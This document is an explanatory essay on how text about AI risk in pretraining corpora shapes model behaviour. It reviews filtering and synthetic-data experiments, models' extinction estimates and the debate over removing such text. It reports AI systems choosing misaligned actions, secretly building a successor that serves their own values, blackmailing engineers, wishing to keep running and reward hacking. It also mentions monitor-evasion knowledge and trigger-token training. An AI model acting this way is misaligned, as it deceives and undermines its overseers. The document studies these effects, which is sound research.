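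Two pieces of work come close to counting the text about AI and its risks, but neither sorts it by source. The forum post *Relevance of harmful intelligence data in training datasets* compares the corpora behind two old models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo. GPT-2 XL carried out a shutdown procedure that the post's author had taught it more often than GPT-Neo did, and the author suggests that its corpus contained more stories of AI going wrong. The models differ in other ways, so this is little more than a guess. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used a list of words about AI, robots and their dangers to flag 9.30% of a large sample of DCLM. They made the list too broad on purpose, so the true share of text about AI risk must be well below that.

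### An audit of AI-risk text

An auditor could work through FineWeb in four steps.

1. **Find the documents.** Keywords can supply candidates. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how newspapers and Twitter users discuss AI, searched for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "bot", and for newspapers analysed only the text within two sentences of a match. Most such passages have nothing to do with danger, so a language model would have to pick out those that discuss serious harm from AI. People should then check samples of both the accepted and the rejected documents.
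2. **Group them by source and year.** The year should be when the author wrote the text, because CCBot may fetch a 2015 essay in 2025. The auditor should also merge mirror sites. GreaterWrong, for example, shows the same posts as LessWrong at different addresses.
3. **Match each site's robots.txt history.** Common Crawl's saved files show when a site began refusing CCBot.
4. **Compare stance.** The auditor should record separately how likely the writer thinks a catastrophe is and how the AI systems in the text behave. A calm news report might quote both Roman Yampolskiy, a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it near zero, without describing any AI that misbehaves.

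FineWeb alone can't show whether a newspaper's articles became rarer because of a block or because the newspaper wrote less about AI. The auditor therefore also needs a list of what each site published, perhaps from its sitemap. Let *c* be the share of a site's published AI-risk articles that appear in the corpus. The effect associated with blocking is then

*R = (c after ÷ c before, for sites that block) ÷ (c after ÷ c before, for sites that stay open)*

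If *c* falls from 40% to 10% for blocking sites and from 40% to 30% for open ones, *R* is 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or one third. The corpus would then contain a third of the articles it would otherwise have included from the blocking sites.

Searching a whole corpus is practical. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) describes an index of 1.5 terabytes of FineWeb-2 that answers every query in under two seconds, and *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) also covers full-text search of training data. *IdeaLens* (2026) uses about a million FineWeb documents already labelled for topic, format and whether an AI wrote them. That sample contains only documents of at least 500 words in eight formats, so it would help an auditor build a classifier but not count the relevant documents.

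### Training on more or less text about AI

A missing newspaper article could affect what a model knows about AI, but researchers have paid more attention to whether the remaining text teaches models to misbehave. The AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), described how this could happen in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. A model learns from the web that AIs deceive people and seek power. When a developer then tells the model that it is an AI, it behaves as it has learned that AIs behave. Turner called this effect self-fulfilling misalignment, because researchers call an AI misaligned if it acts against what its developers and users want.

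A commenter on Turner's post pointed to a possible real case in Anthropic's system card for Claude 4. An early version of the model sometimes mentioned "Jones Foods", an invented chicken company from one of Anthropic's experiments on misaligned AI, as if the company had been involved in the model's training. Mayne and colleagues found something similar in experiments where models learned false claims from documents labelled as fiction.

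Tice and colleagues tested the idea with four models of 6.9 billion parameters. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of DCLM and then on 50 billion tokens of longer documents, other high-quality text and multiple-choice questions, a stage called midtraining. The training data differed in what they contained about AI:

- The unfiltered model had the ordinary text.
- The filtered model had the same corpora without the documents that the word list flagged (9.30% of pretraining data and 7.88% of midtraining data). Other text from the corpora replaced them.
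- A third model had the ordinary text plus about 5.5 billion tokens of generated documents in which an AI misbehaves.
- A fourth had the ordinary text plus the same amount in which an AI faces similar temptations and behaves well.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 had written from texts on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers one aligned and one misaligned action. In one example, an AI is designing its successor and can make the successor follow the developers' specification or secretly serve the AI's own values. For each of the 2,671 questions based on blogs, essays and podcasts, the researchers had generated about 2,800 documents of each kind about similar scenarios. They had generated none for the 1,503 questions based on a textbook, and used those questions to test whether any effect went beyond the scenarios in the added text.

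The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The models in the last two columns had no system prompt (standing instructions that a developer can give an assistant).

| Text about AI | Base model, article questions | Base model, held-out questions | After post-training, article questions | After post-training, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 35 | 29 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 31 | 25 |
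| Misaligned AI added throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9 | 6 | 13 | 10 |
| Misaligned AI added in midtraining only | 67 | 60 | 45 | 38 |
| Misaligned AI added after midtraining | 74 | 68 | 46 | 39 |

Adding text about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the held-out questions. Filtering helped less. Adding text about misaligned AI throughout training made the base model slightly worse on the article questions and no worse on the held-out ones.

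All the models then went through the same post-training, first on about 2.2 million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The gaps narrowed, but the model that had trained on good examples still did best. Unexpectedly, the model trained on misaligned text throughout now chose misaligned actions less often than the unfiltered one (27% against 35%). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training, but they did not test this explanation.

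The timing of the added text seems to matter a great deal. The models in the last two rows of the table got only a tenth as much misaligned text, but they got it late in training and stayed worse than the unfiltered model after post-training. Timing also explains an apparent contradiction with the version of *Alignment Pretraining* that the team posted on LessWrong in December 2025. In that version, the team added the misaligned text only in midtraining, and the model was still worse after post-training, at 60% against 46%. Ordinary web text about AI is spread throughout pretraining, so the more reassuring result is probably closer to what happens in practice.

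### How much the experiment shows

A model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the scores of 45% and 51% are poor evidence that those models favoured misbehaviour. Only the models that received misaligned text late in training clearly favoured it. The filtered model, at 31%, picked the good action more reliably than the unfiltered model, which may have been guessing more often.

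Some of that guessing could come from position bias, a tendency to choose the first or second option regardless of its content. Tice and colleagues presented every question in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest position bias, but this can't easily explain the whole gap. If the filtered model had no position bias, position would have to determine about 72% of the unfiltered model's answers to raise its score from 31% to 45%, and the biases were mostly much smaller than that.

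The word list is a bigger problem for blaming the result on stories about evil machines. Tice and colleagues built it to catch all 230 of their labelled examples of text about hostile AI or other non-human minds, while flagging less than a tenth of the data. A single use of "transformer" or "OpenAI" was enough to remove a document. The list flagged a report on a public meeting about the ethics of military AI, and a podcast transcript that mostly promotes a course on networking. The fall from 45% to 31% therefore shows the effect of removing nearly all text about AI, along with much else. It doesn't show the effect of removing only the frightening parts or only the newspaper reports.

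The researchers trained one model for each condition, and the unfiltered one started from an earlier project's checkpoint. Their error bars cover differences between prompts but not between training runs. A difference of 36 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, but one of four or six points could be.

The large benefit of good examples may also depend on how closely they matched the test, as a commenter on the LessWrong version argued. The held-out questions partly address this, though they concern many of the same temptations. The researchers also tried adding fiction about good AIs during midtraining, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. This worked much less well. The researchers suggest that most of the words in a story describe plot and scenery, and that a small model may not be able to apply a lesson from an adventure story to a question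 about shutdown.

Better post-training might make the choice of pretraining text less important. OLMo 3 7B, an open model of similar size post-trained by its own developers, chose misaligned actions 15% of the time, close to the 13% for the model with good examples. GPT-5.2 chose them less than 1% of the time when prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The questions therefore measure whether a model picks an obviously acceptable action, which a capable model that planned to deceive its developers could easily do.

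The experiment measures how a model predicts an AI will act, which is different from the probability it assigns to a catastrophe. A model could choose the safe action every time and still put the risk of human extinction at 10%. Tice and colleagues did not ask their models for such an estimate, but they have released the models, so others could ask.

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) fine-tuned copies of a model on documents that gave different motives to people who use chatbots. Documents about users who exploit others made the model more distrustful of people, even when these documents made up only 1% of training tokens. Training on text about misaligned AI did not have the same effect. What a model learns about how AIs behave may therefore have little effect on its beliefs about other subjects, perhaps including its forecasts.

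### What models say about the risk

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The models had no web access, and the question used the exact wording of a 2023 survey of AI researchers.

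*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports how people who chose to attend an event on the subject answered a slightly different version of the question.

| Who answered | Median | Mean | Middle 90% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 241 language models | 10% | 10.2% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 5% | 16.2% | 0% to 70% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | 40% to 60% | 50.5% | – |

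The models' estimates of AI risk are higher than the median researcher's but lower than the researchers' average, because a minority of very high estimates raises it. They are far lower than the Harvard audience's estimates. If a model simply adopted the views of the people who care most about AI risk, its estimate should be much higher.

The models agree with one another much more than the researchers do. Their answers have a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23 for the researchers. Kauk averaged five answers from each model, which explains a little of the difference. By Kauk's reliability figures, single answers would have a standard deviation of roughly 5.8 points, still only a quarter of the researchers'. A user who asks several chatbots could easily conclude that experts agree on about 10%.

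Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect their training data, including published surveys, and choices that companies made in post-training. The models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters 18% of the time. If the 10% comes from surveys, losing newspaper articles should hardly change it, because preprints and forum posts report the same results. Other patterns are harder to attribute to surveys. Kauk estimated that the typical answer rises from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. Newer models' estimates are closer together than older models' but no higher.

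When the models were asked for the most likely cause of extinction, 88% of their answers were loss of control over AI and 10% were competition between companies or countries. Almost none were deliberate misuse. This would fit a corpus full of science fiction and forum debate about rogue machines, but the prompt's wording may also have contributed. It defined loss of control as the difficulty of controlling agents "far more intelligent than humans", which may have steered the models toward that answer.

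Kauk used only one English wording, so the 10% is not yet enough to establish what models believe. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) found that models' aversion to algorithms depended on how they were tested. When the prompt included the past performance of both an algorithm and a human, the models generally chose the algorithm even though the human had performed better.

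*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that models also favour AI in everyday advice. When users asked what to study or invest in, most of the models' lists included AI, usually in first place. Changing only a job's title to one related to AI raised the models' salary predictions by about 10%. A model can evidently recommend a career in AI and also give the technology a one-in-ten chance of ending or permanently disempowering humanity. Many people in the industry do the same, so both answers may come from the training text.

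A better way to test the effect of missing text would be to train two matched models, one with newspaper coverage of AI and one without, and ask both for a probability, wording the question several ways. Kauk proposes a related test that withholds published estimates from training.

### Removing AI-risk writing on purpose

If writing about dangerous AI makes models more dangerous, companies could deliberately remove it from training data. A commenter on Turner's post wanted site owners to use robots.txt and limits on download speed to keep crawlers away from discussions of misalignment. If LessWrong and similar sites did this, new corpora would lack much of the writing on AI risk that they would otherwise probably include.

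The argument for removal is that a model would have fewer bad examples to imitate. According to Euronews, Anthropic has blamed Claude's threats against engineers on "internet text that portrays AI as evil". Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* gives some of the evidence. When the company ran a reduced version of its post-training on a smaller model, the rate of such behaviour fell only slightly, so it concluded that pretraining was largely responsible. This is reasonable evidence that the behaviour comes largely from pretraining, but it doesn't show whether stories about evil AI or something else in the corpus caused it.

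Some of the behaviour probably comes from text that has nothing to do with AI. Another commenter on Turner's post looked at an analysis of which training documents most influenced a model's stated wish to keep running. The most influential was a script featuring HAL 9000, and the second was about an exhausted man facing a snake. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), assistants picked up traits from 6,000 stories about human characters, even when the stories showed those traits only through body language. After reading about people who seemed to dislike spreadsheets but never said so, an assistant could start avoiding spreadsheet tasks. Removing every story about robots would still leave many human characters who lie, seek power or fear death.

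The main drawback of removing this material is that a model would have less information about the danger. Raemon, another commenter, wanted to use moderately advanced AI to help make much more powerful AI safe, and couldn't see how it would do that without information about how such systems fail. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Alignment Pretraining*, one of its authors similarly expected filtering to make models much worse at reasoning about AI, which could harm both safety research and the advice that policymakers and the public get. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to support an AI law would also be worse off if the model had never been trained on the arguments.

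Removing text about AI risks from the training data might even cause misbehaviour later. Models in training sometimes find ways to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. A commenter argued that a model with no information about reward hacking would do it less often at first, but would have less context for correcting itself once it did. In reply to a related objection, Turner said he wanted to avoid strengthening a model's habit of deceiving, not to keep it ignorant of deception. A model can know that deception exists without having trained on thousands of examples of AIs deceiving people.

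Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, worried that people would use Turner's idea to silence those who warn about AI. Turner then added a notice urging people to leave human discussion alone and change how companies train AI instead. He doubted that self-censorship would make much difference among trillions of other tokens.

Adding good examples seems a better choice than removing bad ones. When Tice and colleagues did both, the base model chose misaligned actions 4% of the time, compared with 9% when they only added good examples. After post-training, the rates were 16% and 13%, so filtering had no lasting benefit. Adding good examples lowered average scores on general ability tests by two to four percentage points. It also didn't protect the models against later fine-tuning on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, which made all of them broadly misaligned.

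Anthropic also cut the rate of blackmail in its tests from 65% to 19% by adding training documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AIs. This result can't be compared directly with the weak effect of fiction in Tice and colleagues' experiment, because Anthropic combined its stories with the documents about principles and used different models and tests.

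A third option is to keep the text about misaligned AI but limit when a model acts on it. In a later project, O'Brien and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents that describe AIs as aligned except in a special mode, which a new token switches on. They report that this training can confine misaligned behaviour to that mode.

All these methods assume that models misbehave partly because they imitate what they have read. One critic of the LessWrong version thinks the main danger is that a capable AI with almost any goal could achieve more of it by taking power. If so, changing the corpus might hide the early signs without removing the cause. Removing narrow categories of text makes sense under either view. Tice and colleagues give the example of detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, which could help a model work out when it is being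 watched. A company could leave out those details and keep the general arguments about why AI might be dangerous.
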